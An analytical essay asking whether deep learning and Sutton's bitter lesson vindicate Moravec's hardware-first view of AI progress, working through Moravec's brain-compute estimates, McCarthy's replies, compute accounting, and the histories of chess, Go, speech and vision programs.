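# Did deep learning and the bitter lesson vindicate the hardware-first view of AI progress?

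## The question and the terms it needs

The hardware-first view is that the pace of AI progress depends more on available computing power than on new ideas. Hans Moravec, a roboticist then at Stanford, gave an early statement of it in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (May 1976). He argued that the computers of the day were about a million times less powerful than the human brain, and that this shortage explained the field's disappointing results. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, replied the same month in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*. He saw no guarantee that existing ideas would produce human-level AI even with a billion times the computing power, and he thought existing computers could reach that level if programmed well enough.

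Neither man could run the experiment, because the machine it required did not exist. Deep learning, the training of large networks of simple units on examples, has since made their disagreement testable. Researchers can train nearly the same design with very different amounts of computation and measure how the results change. The dispute continues. In *Reflections on 2025*, Albanie (2025) professes belief in what he calls the "Compute Theory of Everything" and traces it to Moravec's essay.

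### Three claims inside one view

Someone who says that hardware comes first may mean any of these:

1. The necessity claim: human-level performance was out of reach until machines were powerful enough, however clever the programs.
2. The sufficiency claim: once the power is affordable, adequate programs follow soon, without a rare conceptual breakthrough.
3. The dating claim: one can read the arrival date of human-level AI off the growth curve of computing power.

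An invented case shows how necessity and sufficiency can each hold without the other. Suppose no program can interpret between two spoken languages as well as a professional unless it runs on a machine of a certain speed, and laboratories can first afford such a machine in 2010. If engineers have a good interpreting program by 2013, after trying variations on what they already had, both necessity and sufficiency hold. If the field has to wait until 2040 for somebody to think of the right kind of program, necessity still holds, since nothing could have worked before 2010, but sufficiency fails. Suppose instead that the program arrives in 2013, but a programmer later finds a way to get the same quality from a 1990 computer. Then necessity fails, but sufficiency still holds because the extra power was enough, even though it wasn't needed.

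To predict a specific year, the dating claim needs both necessity and sufficiency, plus an estimate of how much computing power human-level performance takes. With necessity alone, the curve gives only an earliest date for human-level AI, and with sufficiency alone, only a latest one. Moravec reckoned in 1976 that the price of computing normally fell tenfold every five years. At that rate, underestimating the required power by a factor of a thousand makes the predicted date fifteen years too early. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) extrapolated to cheap machines of the required power in the 2020s. That was a prediction about hardware, and it becomes a prediction about intelligence only if one also accepts the sufficiency claim.

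McCarthy denied that more computing power was necessary for AI and doubted that it was sufficient, yet he granted that the shortest path to AI "may well include the million-fold increase" that Moravec wanted. Three decades later, in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) still thought that the computers of thirty years earlier had been fast enough, "if only we knew how to program them". He added that most AI researchers believed new fundamental ideas were necessary, and concluded that nobody could predict the date.

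Moravec's own wording is in places weaker than the three claims. He called the search for methods that need less computation a slow way to get the job done, which is weaker than calling it hopeless. He also expected progress to come partly from new ideas, through "incremental improvements and occasional insights into sub-problems". So under the sufficiency claim, somebody still has to write the programs, but the wait for them is not long and does not depend on a discovery that might never come.

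The argument took its present form in March 2019, when Sutton argued in *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods that use growing computation beat, in the long run, methods that build in human knowledge. Six days later, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* that every success so far has needed substantial human ingenuity, and that Sutton does not count the ingenuity that has moved into designing networks and preparing their data. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), and again in *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), that AI will stay unreliable until its builders combine learning with innate structure, explicit knowledge and internal models of the world.

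Sutton's thesis partly overlaps with Moravec's. Sutton compares two kinds of method but does not specify the level of computing power at which machines would reach human ability, or the year, so one could accept his whole thesis and still reject the dating claim. The objections of Brooks and Marcus, if they are right, mainly weaken the sufficiency claim.

### Neural networks

An ordinary program consists of instructions that a person wrote. A neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products, applies a simple function to the sum and passes the result on. The weights make up nearly all of the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine what it does. A large model has many billions of parameters. Engineers choose how to connect the units, which is the network's architecture,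 but they don't write the weights by hand.

Training sets the network's weights, which start out as random numbers. The network receives an example, say a stretch of text with the next word hidden, and produces a guess. An algorithm then works out how each weight contributed to the error and shifts it slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Repeated over an enormous number of examples, these small corrections produce a network whose inner layers respond to useful patterns that no programmer specified. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, gives the example of a network that processes images, in which early layers may come to detect edges and basic shapes, and deeper layers combine these into faces or objects.

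Inference means running the finished model on new input with its weights fixed. People supply the architecture, the data and the training procedure, and computation supplies the rest. Much of the disagreement between Sutton and his critics is about how much credit people and computation each deserve.

### Compute and how to count it

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system. The usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. FLOP/s measures speed, the number of such operations a machine performs each second. Writers also use "compute" to mean the chips themselves or their speed. Moravec measured speed in MIPS, millions of instructions per second, which converts only roughly into FLOP/s because one instruction may do more or less work than one arithmetic operation.

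For a standard language model the count is simple. Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition whenever the network processes a token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Running the model therefore costs about 2 FLOP per parameter per token. Training adds the correction step, which costs roughly twice as much again, for a total of about 6. With *N* parameters and *D* tokens of training text, training compute *C* is approximately

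*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text would take about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The record-setting systems of 2016 to 2022 listed in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) used between about 4 × 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP. The largest training runs of 2025 probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Inside Privacy's summary of the Safety Report, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

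The difference between total computation and speed matters for reading Moravec. His factor of a million compared the speed of a working brain with that of a working computer, and it concerned what a machine needs to run an intelligent program. A neural network must also be trained first. To produce ten tokens a second, the model with 100 billion parameters needs a machine that sustains 2 × 10¹² FLOP/s. Training it on that same machine would take 3 × 10¹² seconds, or about 95,000 years. Anyone who claims that computers are now powerful enough should therefore specify whether they mean enough to run an intelligent program or enough to train one.

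### Where developers spend compute

Pretraining is the first and usually the largest phase of training a language model. The model learns to predict text by training on billions or trillions of examples. This phase takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining. The model attempts a task, such as a mathematics problem whose answer a program can check, and the training algorithm strengthens whatever led to a correct result. The model therefore learns from the results of its own attempts rather than from existing text, as it does in pretraining. Much of the compute goes into generating the attempts.

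Inference-time compute is the computation a trained model uses to answer a question. The model's weights no longer change, but developers can have it write out a long series of intermediate steps, or make many attempts and keep the best. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the first method with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until someone grinds it, and stays dry until someone drowns it. One system answered immediately with a sugar cube. Another first listed a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compared them with the clues, and chose the coffee bean.

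Developers pay for pretraining and reinforcement learning once per model, but they pay for inference-time compute with every question. One kind of compute can partly substitute for another. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which a model's score on a difficult mathematics test rises with either more reinforcement learning or more inference-time compute. To judge the hardware-first view from a slowdown in pretraining, one would therefore need to know whether developers could get similar gains by using the compute elsewhere.

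### Cheaper chips, larger budgets, longer runs

The compute behind a training run can grow for reasons that have little to do with one another. Let *M* be the money that a developer puts into chips, *V* the speed that a dollar buys, in FLOP/s, and *T* the length of the run in seconds. Then

*C* = *M* × *V* × *T*

Suppose that *C* grows a thousandfold. At Moravec's rate of tenfold every five years, cheaper chips alone could produce that growth in fifteen years. It could also happen in five years if, to use invented figures, chips offered ten times as much speed per dollar, budgets grew 25 times and runs lasted four times as long. A graph of compute against performance would look the same in both cases, but the two cases would support different conclusions about the hardware-first view.

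Cheaper chips are the source that fits the dating claim. Every laboratory gains from them without a bigger budget, and buyers across the whole computer market pay for the improvement, so a forecaster can project the trend without knowing anything about AI. Moravec made this kind of forecast in 1976, when he asked what a fixed million dollars would buy in ten years. Sutton also gives the "continued exponentially falling cost per unit of computation" as the ultimate reason for his lesson.

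Investors choose whether and when to spend money on compute. They tend to spend more after a result has impressed them, so some of the growth in compute is an effect of progress as well as a cause, and a good new method may have started it. Suppose an ability appeared only when somebody paid for a hundred times more compute. That would fit the necessity claim well, but a forecaster looking only at chip prices would have got the date wrong. Budgets are also limited. The Safety Report already puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, and nobody can keep multiplying that by 25. Brooks treated spending and chip improvement separately in 2019, when he complained that only very large companies could afford the training costs and that chips were improving more slowly.

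The price of computing can fall without researchers getting access to more of it. In Moravec's history of the field, as Albanie retells it, AI researchers worked on machines of about 1 MIPS from roughly 1960 to 1990. Hardware improved throughout, but funding kept each research machine small while the number of researchers grew.

Growth in compute from longer training runs is the hardest to extrapolate. A developer who stretches a run from one month to four gets four times the compute from the same chips. Another fourfold increase would require a sixteen-month run, and a competitor could start later with faster chips and finish first.

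## Moravec's case that computing power comes first

Moravec came to his view by working with robots that could barely see. They stopped for up to fifteen minutes after every metre to process their camera images, according to Infobae's *En 1988 anticipó inteligencia artificial de nivel humano en 2028* (2026), a Spanish-language article about a *New York* magazine profile of him. McCarthy, one of his two doctoral supervisors at Stanford, had co-written the 1955 Dartmouth proposal, which gave artificial intelligence its name and attributed slow progress to programmers' inability to write the right program. While his elders thought of the mind mainly as abstract reasoning, Moravec thought that perception, movement and the brain's constant unconscious calculation mattered more, so he began with the eye when he tried to measure what computers lacked.

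### Octopuses and aeroplanes

Moravec opened the 1976 essay by pointing out that octopuses, birds and mammals evolved intelligence separately. The last ancestor that octopuses share with vertebrates was something like a hydra, with only a primitive net of nerves. He described a film in which an octopus, after many failed attempts, pulls the cork from a sealed fishbowl to reach the lobster inside. He reasoned that if evolution had produced intelligence several times by trial and error, engineers should be able to do it fairly soon. The most intelligent animals also had very large nervous systems. He estimated about a hundred billion neurons for anything near human level, compared with a million for a bee.

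He then compared AI with powered flight. Birds and insects had shown that flight was possible long before people managed it, but Samuel Langley's steam-powered aircraft had too little power for its weight. Moravec wrote that with enough power "a shingle will fly", and that engineers do best to refine their aerodynamics after flying some bad aeroplanes. The analogy is weaker than it seems, because aircraft builders already knew that they needed thrust to get off the ground, while in 1976 nobody knew what an AI researcher should do with a million times more computing power.

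Moravec answered that "there are known brute force solutions to most AI problems" and that only slow machines made them impractical. A brute-force solution tries huge numbers of possibilities, or applies simple operations everywhere, and uses little knowledge to reduce the work. Moravec did not name any of these solutions in the passage.

In the same paragraph, Moravec made a better argument, that more computing power would let researchers run rival schemes that were then too slow to try, compare the results, and improve whatever worked. Compilers, which translate programs into machine code, could take over the work of making that code fast. Programs for symbolic algebra would speed up the theory. Each gain would improve the tools that produced the next one, so clumsy programs would help build better ones. This argument supports the sufficiency claim without requiring anyone to know the right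 method in advance, although someone still has to think of trying a good one.

Moravec thought "scientific snobbery" made the leaders of the field resist this way of working. They wanted AI to resemble theoretical physics, where you find the laws first and the rest is easy. He asked where space travel would be if Goddard and von Braun had looked for universal laws of rocket construction before building any rockets.

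### The millionfold gap

His standard of comparison was the PDP-10, the usual computer in AI laboratories, in its KA-10 version. He assumed that the whole human visual system works about as hard as the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The eye handles about ten images a second, each of roughly a million points. The visual cortex is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that performs one simple operation, such as subtracting the average brightness around each point so that edges stand out. Human vision therefore performs

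10 images × 1,000 operations = 10,000 whole-image operations per second

A carefully written PDP-10 program needed at least 160 seconds for one such operation on an image of that size. Multiplying 10,000 by 160 gives a shortfall by a factor of 1.6 million. Moravec reduced this to 100,000 because a programmed computer can skip parts of a picture that don't need full processing.

He also compared the whole brain with the PDP-10 by a second method, which measured power in bits per second. The measure takes the logarithm of the number of different states a system could reach in a given time. Forty billion neurons, each able to switch on or off every thousandth of a second, come to 40 trillion bits per second. The PDP-10 reached at most 27 million, which made the brain about a million times more powerful by this measure. However, a circuit that produced random noise would also score well, because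 the measure counts unpredictability whether or not it is useful. Both methods also assume that evolution used neurons efficiently, so their rough agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks.

Part of the shortage was due to budgets. Moravec (1978) pointed out in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* that the largest scientific computers were about 100 times as fast as the KA-10 but cost around $10 million, against half a million for a new KA-10. By his 1976 figures, a researcher who shared a computer with other users and worked in a convenient but slow programming language could be left with a thousandth of its power.

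Moravec expected the price of computing to fall a hundredfold in five years, as microprocessors went into washing machines and cars, and tenfold in the next five. On that basis, he expected a million dollars to buy human-equivalent computing power by about 1986, which was far too early. Much of the rest of the essay describes a design for connecting and programming large numbers of small processors.

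### McCarthy's objections

McCarthy's reply, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, is about a page of short remarks, opening with his general doubts about the sufficiency and necessity claims. He was less confident about vision, writing only that existing computers could "perhaps" reach human level.

He called the statement about known brute-force solutions "simply false" and argued the point with Moravec's own numbers. If seeing consists of a thousand simple operations on an image, each taking 160 seconds, a PDP-10 should fully process one picture in 160,000 seconds, a little under two days. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. A newer KL-10 should take 32,000 seconds, or about nine hours. So if anyone really had a brute-force solution to vision, it "should be demonstrable".

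This is the best argument in the exchange because it separates speed from knowledge. A slow computer with the right program gives the right answer late. If no program gives the right answer even after two days, then the right program is missing, and the sufficiency claim has less support. Moravec repeated the brute-force sentence word for word in 1978 in an essay that still listed seeing among the tasks with the most disappointing results.

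Moravec's argument from experiment withstands this objection better than his brute-force claim does. At nearly two days per picture, a researcher sees fewer than 200 results a year, and finding the right thousand operations might take many thousands of attempts. McCarthy showed that a solution wasn't already known, but he didn't show that people could find one at that speed.

McCarthy also thought that Moravec had allowed too little for skipping parts of the picture, since going from 1.6 million to 100,000 is only a sixteenfold reduction. A larger allowance would shrink the gap and bring forward any date calculated from it. He rejected the argument for neural nets based on their presence in animals, though he admitted that he might have misunderstood it. He wrote that evolution can't reach every design an engineer can, so the presence of neural nets in intelligent animals doesn't mean that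 intelligent machines need them, which counts against the necessity claim.

He did not challenge the price forecast. The dating claim still fails on his view, because he doubted the other two. He conceded that the shortest path might include Moravec's millionfold increase, but this supports none of the three claims as they stand. It concedes only that buying computing power may be the quickest way forward, even if a sufficiently clever programmer could do without it.

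### The retina estimate of 1998

By 1998 robot-vision programs could do some of what the retina does, which gave Moravec a more direct way to convert nerve tissue into computing power. The retina reports edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. Programs needed about 100 instructions for each such detection. So

100 instructions × 1,000,000 detections × 10 per second = 1,000 MIPS

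The human brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, and

1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS

The multiplication by volume is the least certain step. Moravec also put the number of neurons at about 100 million in the retina and 100 billion in the brain. Scaling by neurons instead of volume makes the brain only 1,000 times larger than the retina and lowers the estimate to 1 million MIPS, a hundredth of his figure. It's hard to say which ratio is better. Volume includes a lot of wiring, while counting neurons gives a retinal cell the same weight as a brain cell, which by his figures has a thousand connections.

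His estimates also rose over time. In 1976 he thought a million machines of slightly under 1 MIPS each would be enough, or about 1 million MIPS in total. Infobae reports that by 1988 his figure was ten trillion operations a second, or about 10 million MIPS, counting each operation as an instruction. His 1998 figure was ten times higher again. Each increase made the predicted date later.

Moravec's estimate also assumes efficient software. Spread over 100 billion neurons, 100 million MIPS comes to 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron. Moravec conceded that this is probably too little to simulate a real neuron, which can fire 1,000 precisely timed pulses in a second. His figure is for "very efficient programs" that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together. Programmers could write such programs for the retina because they knew what it computes, but nobody knew this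 for most of the brain. The estimate therefore gives the power a machine would need once somebody had written software as efficient as the retina routines, and that software was what McCarthy had doubts about.

Moravec checked his estimate for the brain against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and chess programs on ordinary computers used about 16,000 instructions per position. Multiplying the two gives roughly 3 million MIPS, or 1/30 of his estimate. Most of that power was in special chips that could only play chess. In *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) put the general-purpose part of the machine at only about 1,000 MIPS.

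Kasparov and Deep Blue played at nearly the same level, so Moravec concluded that Kasparov could apply about 1/30 of his brainpower to chess, which he found plausible. But he had no independent measurement of that fraction. If he had put the brain at 10 million MIPS, the fraction would have been about a third, and at a billion MIPS, about 1/300. Either would be hard to rule out. The comparison is evidence against very low estimates, because if the brain were equivalent to only 1 million MIPS, an estimate based on the number of neurons, Kasparov would have nearly matched a machine with three times the power of his entire brain. Even that is possible, since people may choose chess moves by methods that need far less calculation than Deep Blue's.

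### What each level of power made possible

Moravec's other evidence in 1998 was a ladder of abilities in machine vision, arranged by the computing power that each one needed.

| Power | What programs could do | Moravec's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 MIPS | Track a white line or spot against a mottled background | Early robot vision |
| 10 MIPS | Follow complex patches of grey | Smart bombs, cruise missiles, early self-driving vans |
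| 100 MIPS | Follow moderately unpredictable features such as roads | Long trips by the self-driving vehicle Navlab |
| 1,000 MIPS | Get a coarse three-dimensional picture of the surroundings | Several stereo-vision programs, one of them his own |
| 10,000 MIPS | Find three-dimensional objects in clutter | Demonstrations that took about an hour at 10 MIPS |

By Moravec's account, AI programs had only about 1 MIPS to work with until 1990, then took on harder tasks within a few years as computing power grew. That timing fits the hardware-first view, but it also fits others, because the later programs could draw on decades of research.

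The last row is the most informative because it shows that a 10-MIPS machine could already find objects in clutter, though it took an hour. A machine a thousand times faster would take under four seconds, which is fast enough for a working robot. The extra power made an existing ability useful, so this example supports the necessity claim only for tasks with a deadline.

A computer can be too slow to be useful even when there is no deadline. In 1996 a theorem-proving program called EQP proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. It ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer. On an older 1-MIPS computer, the same run would have taken almost five years. McCarthy could truthfully have said that the older computer was powerful enough, but hardly anyone would have started such a long run without knowing that it would succeed.

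Moravec noticed that programs changed as computers got faster. At 1 MIPS the best results came from hand-written code that got the most out of each instruction. At 100 MIPS programs weighed so many hypotheses, with so many adjustable numbers, that learning procedures set those numbers better than "overburdened programmers" could. Programs for reading printed text changed in the same way. At 10 MIPS they relied on hand-made detectors for parts of letters, and above 100 MIPS they learned unusual typefaces from examples. Sphinx II, a speech recogniser from 1992, learned from hundreds of hours of recordings by thousands of volunteers.

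He found a parallel in biology. An insect's genome is large enough to specify the connections of all its neurons, but the human genome holds only a few billion bits for 100 billion neurons, so most of the detail in a human brain has to come from experience. The sufficiency claim is also easier to believe if learning fills in most of a program, because people then have less to work out themselves.

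Moravec did not expect the learning method that succeeded. According to Infobae, he had thought that advanced AI would consist of hand-designed modules for particular abilities. Geoffrey Hinton was working on neural networks a few metres from his office at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1980s, and Moravec considered the work a dead end. In the interview he joked about how quickly Hinton's "silly ideas" had led to machines that could pass for human in conversation. His mistake suggests that even a good forecast of computing power is little help in predicting which programs will use it. It doesn't refute the sufficiency claim, which doesn't require anyone to predict the successful method.

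Moravec came closer in describing how robots would learn. Big computers at the factory, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as anything that fits in a robot, would work through large sets of examples under human supervision. The company would then copy the results into any number of robots with modest processors. Developers of language models now work in much the same way, training a model once at great expense and then making many cheap copies of it.

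But a factor of 1,000 is small by present standards. The model in the earlier example, which needs 95,000 years of training on a machine just fast enough to run it, would still need 95 years on a factory computer 1,000 times faster. To finish in about five weeks, it would need a factory computer a million times faster than the original machine. Moravec's figure of 100 million MIPS covers the robot's own computer but not the training.

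### Present-day defenders

Albanie, who works on evaluating AI systems, set out his Compute Theory of Everything in a December 2025 essay that is comic in tone, though he means the thesis seriously. He came to it after working in a computer-vision group at Oxford, where he spent months designing inductive biases, the assumptions that designers build into a learning system, such as that an object looks the same wherever it appears in an image. In early 2021 a simple system with far more pretraining compute beat his approach, which left him in shock. He learned only later that Moravec had made the argument in 1976. He thinks engineers rarely accept it until something similar happens in a field they know well, and he says many of his sceptical colleagues accepted it in 2025.

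Albanie offers mostly testimony. It has some value because he knew the field well and had reasons to hope for the opposite result, but we can't infer from one defeat in computer vision how often scale beats design. He also oversimplifies Moravec's view. In his retelling, intelligence turns up whenever the universe "leaves a pile of neurons unattended", but Moravec had stressed that neurons form efficient and clever assemblies, which is why he thought a computer would need efficient programs to match them.

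Albanie most values the opening sentence of Moravec's 1998 abstract, in which Moravec writes that AI performance "tends to improve at the same pace" as researchers' access to faster hardware. Albanie infers from this that no plateau is near, since the computers due in the next few years will be far more powerful than those of 2025. That follows only if faster hardware causes the improvement, and in that sentence Moravec claims only that the two have improved together.

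Gwern (2026), in *30 Questions for Hans Moravec*, also admires Moravec, writing of his "vindication" and calling his 1988 hardware forecast remarkably accurate. But several of the questions address weak points in Moravec's case. One is whether he would still extrapolate from the retina today, or would start from training compute, data or the efficiency of algorithms. Another, from a revised list that Gwern had the language model GPT-5.5 Pro draw up, is which part of the forecast was "genuinely right" and which was right by accident.

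Albanie takes Sutton's 2019 essay to be an explicit statement of the principle he found in Moravec. Sutton, however, drew his evidence from how rival methods in games, speech and vision fared as computers improved, so his argument doesn't depend on any estimate of the brain's computing power.

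## Sutton's bitter lesson

Sutton, who has spent most of his career on reinforcement learning, wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay about the habits of AI researchers. He starts with the falling price of computation. Researchers who treat the available computation as fixed during a project have few ways to improve a program except by adding what people know about the task. Sutton grants that this "always helps in the short term" but argues that in the long run it "plateaus and even inhibits further progress". As much more computation becomes available, researchers who scale up search and learning overtake those who relied on human knowledge. He calls the lesson bitter because search and learning beat the approach that researchers preferred.

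Sutton accepts that human knowledge and heavy computation "need not run counter to each other", but he gives three reasons why they do in practice. Time spent on one is lost to the other, people become committed to their approach, and built-in knowledge complicates a program in ways that make it harder to scale. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001), an account of the machine that beat Kasparov, describes a conflict of this kind in chess, where extra knowledge can slow an ordinary program so much that it plays worse.

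Sutton also gives a reason to expect the pattern to continue. He thinks the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", so nobody will find a simple way to write down how to think about space, objects or other agents. He concludes that programmers should build in only methods that can discover how to do this. His claim about complexity goes further than the historical argument because it covers every future attempt, and he offers no separate evidence for it.

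*Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025), a work on efficient network designs, traces a popular belief that "Scale Is All You Need" to Sutton's essay, but leaves open whether Sutton or his readers were responsible. The essay doesn't support the slogan, because Sutton recommends methods that keep improving with more computation, and someone has to find those methods first.

### How search and learning use computation

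A search-based chess program looks at its legal moves, then at the replies to each, then at its answers to those replies. At some depth it stops and scores each position with an evaluation function, a formula that estimates which side is winning. It then works backwards to its best first move, assuming both players choose well.

Search can use almost any amount of computation, but the benefit grows slowly. A chess position has about 35 legal moves, so looking four moves ahead, two by each side, means examining about 35⁴, or 1.5 million, positions. Programs can skip most of them, because one good reply is enough to show that a move is bad. Hsu (1999), who designed Deep Blue's chips, estimated in *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips* that the search actually grows about a thousandfold for every four moves. A computer a thousand times faster can therefore look only two moves further ahead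 for each side. At Moravec's rate, computers take fifteen years to become that much faster.

People can also improve the search itself. A program that stops searching in the middle of an exchange of pieces may count itself a queen ahead when it is about to lose its own queen. Quiescence search avoids this by continuing past the normal limit until the captures are over. Hsu cites an early measurement in which this helped as much as searching four moves deeper, and it usually multiplies the number of positions searched by only two to four. Since searching four more moves could take a thousand times as much computation, the idea helped as much as a computer up to several hundred times faster. Sutton could fairly count it as an advance in a general method, but it didn't come from faster chips.

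Developers can also use more computation for learning, by training a larger network, training it on more examples, or having a program make its own examples by playing against itself. A faster computer applies a hand-written rule more quickly but doesn't improve the rule.

### Chess

Sutton describes Kasparov's defeat in 1997 as the victory of a "simpler, search-based approach" over researchers who wanted to use human understanding of chess. The broad history supports him. According to Hsu, early programs tried to imitate human thought, until Chess 4.5 showed in the late 1970s that relying on fast hardware might work better. Faster machines then became the top chess players. One of Hsu's original goals was to see what would happen if he made such a machine about a thousand times faster.

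Deep Blue nevertheless contained a great deal of chess knowledge. Its chips recognised about 8,000 features of a position, and the team created and adjusted most of them by hand. One rule gave a rook blocked by a pawn about half the credit for a clear path if the pawn could capture an enemy pawn. Campbell and colleagues say this rule was critically important in the second game of the 1997 match. Grandmasters also helped to prepare an opening book of about 4,000 positions, and a database of 700,000 games influenced the machine's choices once a game left the book. Some of this work made little difference, since the openings prepared for Kasparov never came up.

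The first match, in 1996, had been level after four games. Kasparov then found the machine's weaknesses and won the last two. Hsu concluded that speed alone wasn't enough, and he prioritized chess knowledge over speed when he redesigned the chip. The team spent most of its time between the matches on the evaluation function. But it also increased the number of chips from 216 to 480 and roughly doubled the search speed, so we can't tell from the 1997 result how much each change contributed.

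Michael Nielsen, who describes himself as a non-expert outsider, calls Deep Blue a hybrid of search and expert knowledge, which seems right. Programs that imitated human thinking lost, but knowledge of what makes a position good was still useful. Twenty years later, when Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) introduced AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing itself, the strongest chess programs still used evaluation functions that human experts had refined over decades. Nielsen guesses that Deep Blue would have easily beaten AlphaZero's approach if someone had tried it in 1997.

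### Go

Sutton writes that attempts to avoid search in Go by using human knowledge "proved irrelevant, or worse" once researchers applied search effectively at scale. The word "effectively" matters because the search methods used in chess didn't work in Go. A Go player has about 250 legal moves each turn, and a game lasts about 150 moves. Programmers also lacked a good formula for scoring positions. In 2006 researchers introduced Monte Carlo tree search, which scores a position by playing many quick games from it to the end, trying moves more often if they have done well so far. Programs using it reached strong amateur level.

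DeepMind's AlphaGo added neural networks to this search and learned from people first. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) trained one network on 30 million positions from an online Go server. It predicted the expert's move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier system. Further training through self-play produced a network that beat the original in more than 80% of games. Yet the original worked better inside AlphaGo's search, presumably because people consider a wider range of promising moves. A separate network learned from self-play to estimate who was winning.

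AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015, and a later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016. Human knowledge contributed to both victories, but Sutton could reply that this knowledge came from recorded games, and that learning from examples is a general method.

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games. David Silver, the first author, had been Sutton's doctoral student. The program also dropped the hand-made descriptions of the board and the quick games played to the end, and merged the two networks into one. It knew the rules and began with random moves. During training games, it ran a search before every move. Training then brought the network's preferred moves closer to those the search had chosen, and its forecasts closer to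 the actual results. A better network made the next search stronger. In three days the program played 4.9 million games against itself. At 0.4 seconds a move and 150 moves a game, playing them one after another would have taken about nine years.

The ratings below use the Elo scale, on which a 200-point lead means a 75% chance of winning. DeepMind (2017) rated Crazy Stone, one of the strongest earlier programs, at about 1,900.

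| Program | Rating | Source of its skill |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 | Human games, then self-play |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 | Similar to AlphaGo Fan |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 | AlphaGo Zero's algorithm and network design, plus human games and features |
| AlphaGo Zero | 5,185 | Self-play only |

AlphaGo Zero is rated 1,446 points above AlphaGo Lee. AlphaGo Master, which still used human material, is rated 1,119 points above AlphaGo Lee, so more than three quarters of the improvement came without giving up human knowledge. The comparison isn't exact, because the programs may have had different amounts of training. Silver and colleagues also tested the network design separately and found that a residual network, which has shortcuts that let signals skip layers, added over 600 points to AlphaGo's rating. Merging AlphaGo's two networks into one added about another 600.

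Another of their experiments supports Sutton more directly. They trained a network of the same design to copy human experts. That network was stronger at first, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours. This fits Sutton's pattern, in which human knowledge helps early and then becomes a limit. People still supplied the rules, the tree search and a network suited to a grid, and Marcus bases an objection on this.

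### Speech and vision

Sutton's history of speech recognition begins with a competition sponsored in the 1970s by DARPA, the American defence research agency. Some entrants used knowledge of words, phonemes (the basic sounds of a language) and the human vocal tract. By Sutton's account, they lost to newer statistical methods, based on hidden Markov models, that did much more computation. He names no systems and gives no error rates, so readers can't judge from the essay how large the advantage was or how much of it came from computation.

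A hidden Markov model treats speech as a chain of states that the listener can't observe directly, each roughly a part of a phoneme. Each state has probabilities for the sounds it produces and for which state comes next. Training adjusts these probabilities to fit recordings, and the recogniser then searches for the words most likely to have produced the audio. With more computation, developers can use more recordings and more states, and the recogniser can compare more possible sentences. Such systems didn't use hand-written rules for recognising each sound, but they still relied on knowledge of speech and usually kept a human-made dictionary that split words into phonemes.

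Sutton lists several ideas that vision researchers have discarded, including searching for edges and using SIFT features, a hand-designed way to describe distinctive points in an image. Modern networks, he writes, "use only the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances". Convolution means applying the same small set of weights at every position in an image. A detector covering three points by three needs nine weights, while a unit connected separately to each point of a million-point image needs a million. Whatever the network learns about one corner of an image also applies to the rest.

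But convolution builds in assumptions about space and symmetry, and Sutton lists both among the things that programmers should not build in. His example therefore shows that a few broad assumptions beat many specific ones, which is a weaker claim than his general advice requires. Later vision networks worked with even fewer built-in assumptions.

Stronger assumptions may still help where people can state them exactly. Nielsen quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer, who says some physics problems are nearly hopeless for ordinary deep learning but become workable when researchers build in the symmetries. DeepMind's Danilo Rezende agreed and suggested that the bitter lesson applies more where human knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically.

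### Sutton and Moravec compared

| | Moravec | Sutton |
|---|---|---|
| What he compares | Computers with nervous systems | Rival methods for the same task |
| Power needed for human-level AI | 100 million MIPS, in his 1998 estimate | No figure |
| Date | Cheap machines of that power in the 2020s | No date |
| Why researchers resist | Scientific snobbery | Short-term gains and attachment to their own ideas |
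| What people should write | Efficient programs, improved by experiment | General methods of search and learning |

Sutton and Moravec both attribute progress to the falling price of computation, but they disagree about what kind of programs would succeed. If Sutton is right, someone who believed Moravec's hardware forecast and built the hand-designed modules Moravec expected would eventually have been outperformed by someone who trained a general network.

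Sutton's case also holds if Moravec's arithmetic is wrong, because it depends only on search having beaten the alternatives. Moravec credited Deep Blue with about 3 million MIPS. Hsu gives 200 million positions a second and up to 40,000 instructions for each, which comes to as much as 8 million MIPS. That figure would raise the share of Kasparov's brain that Moravec assigned to chess from 1/30 to about 1/12.

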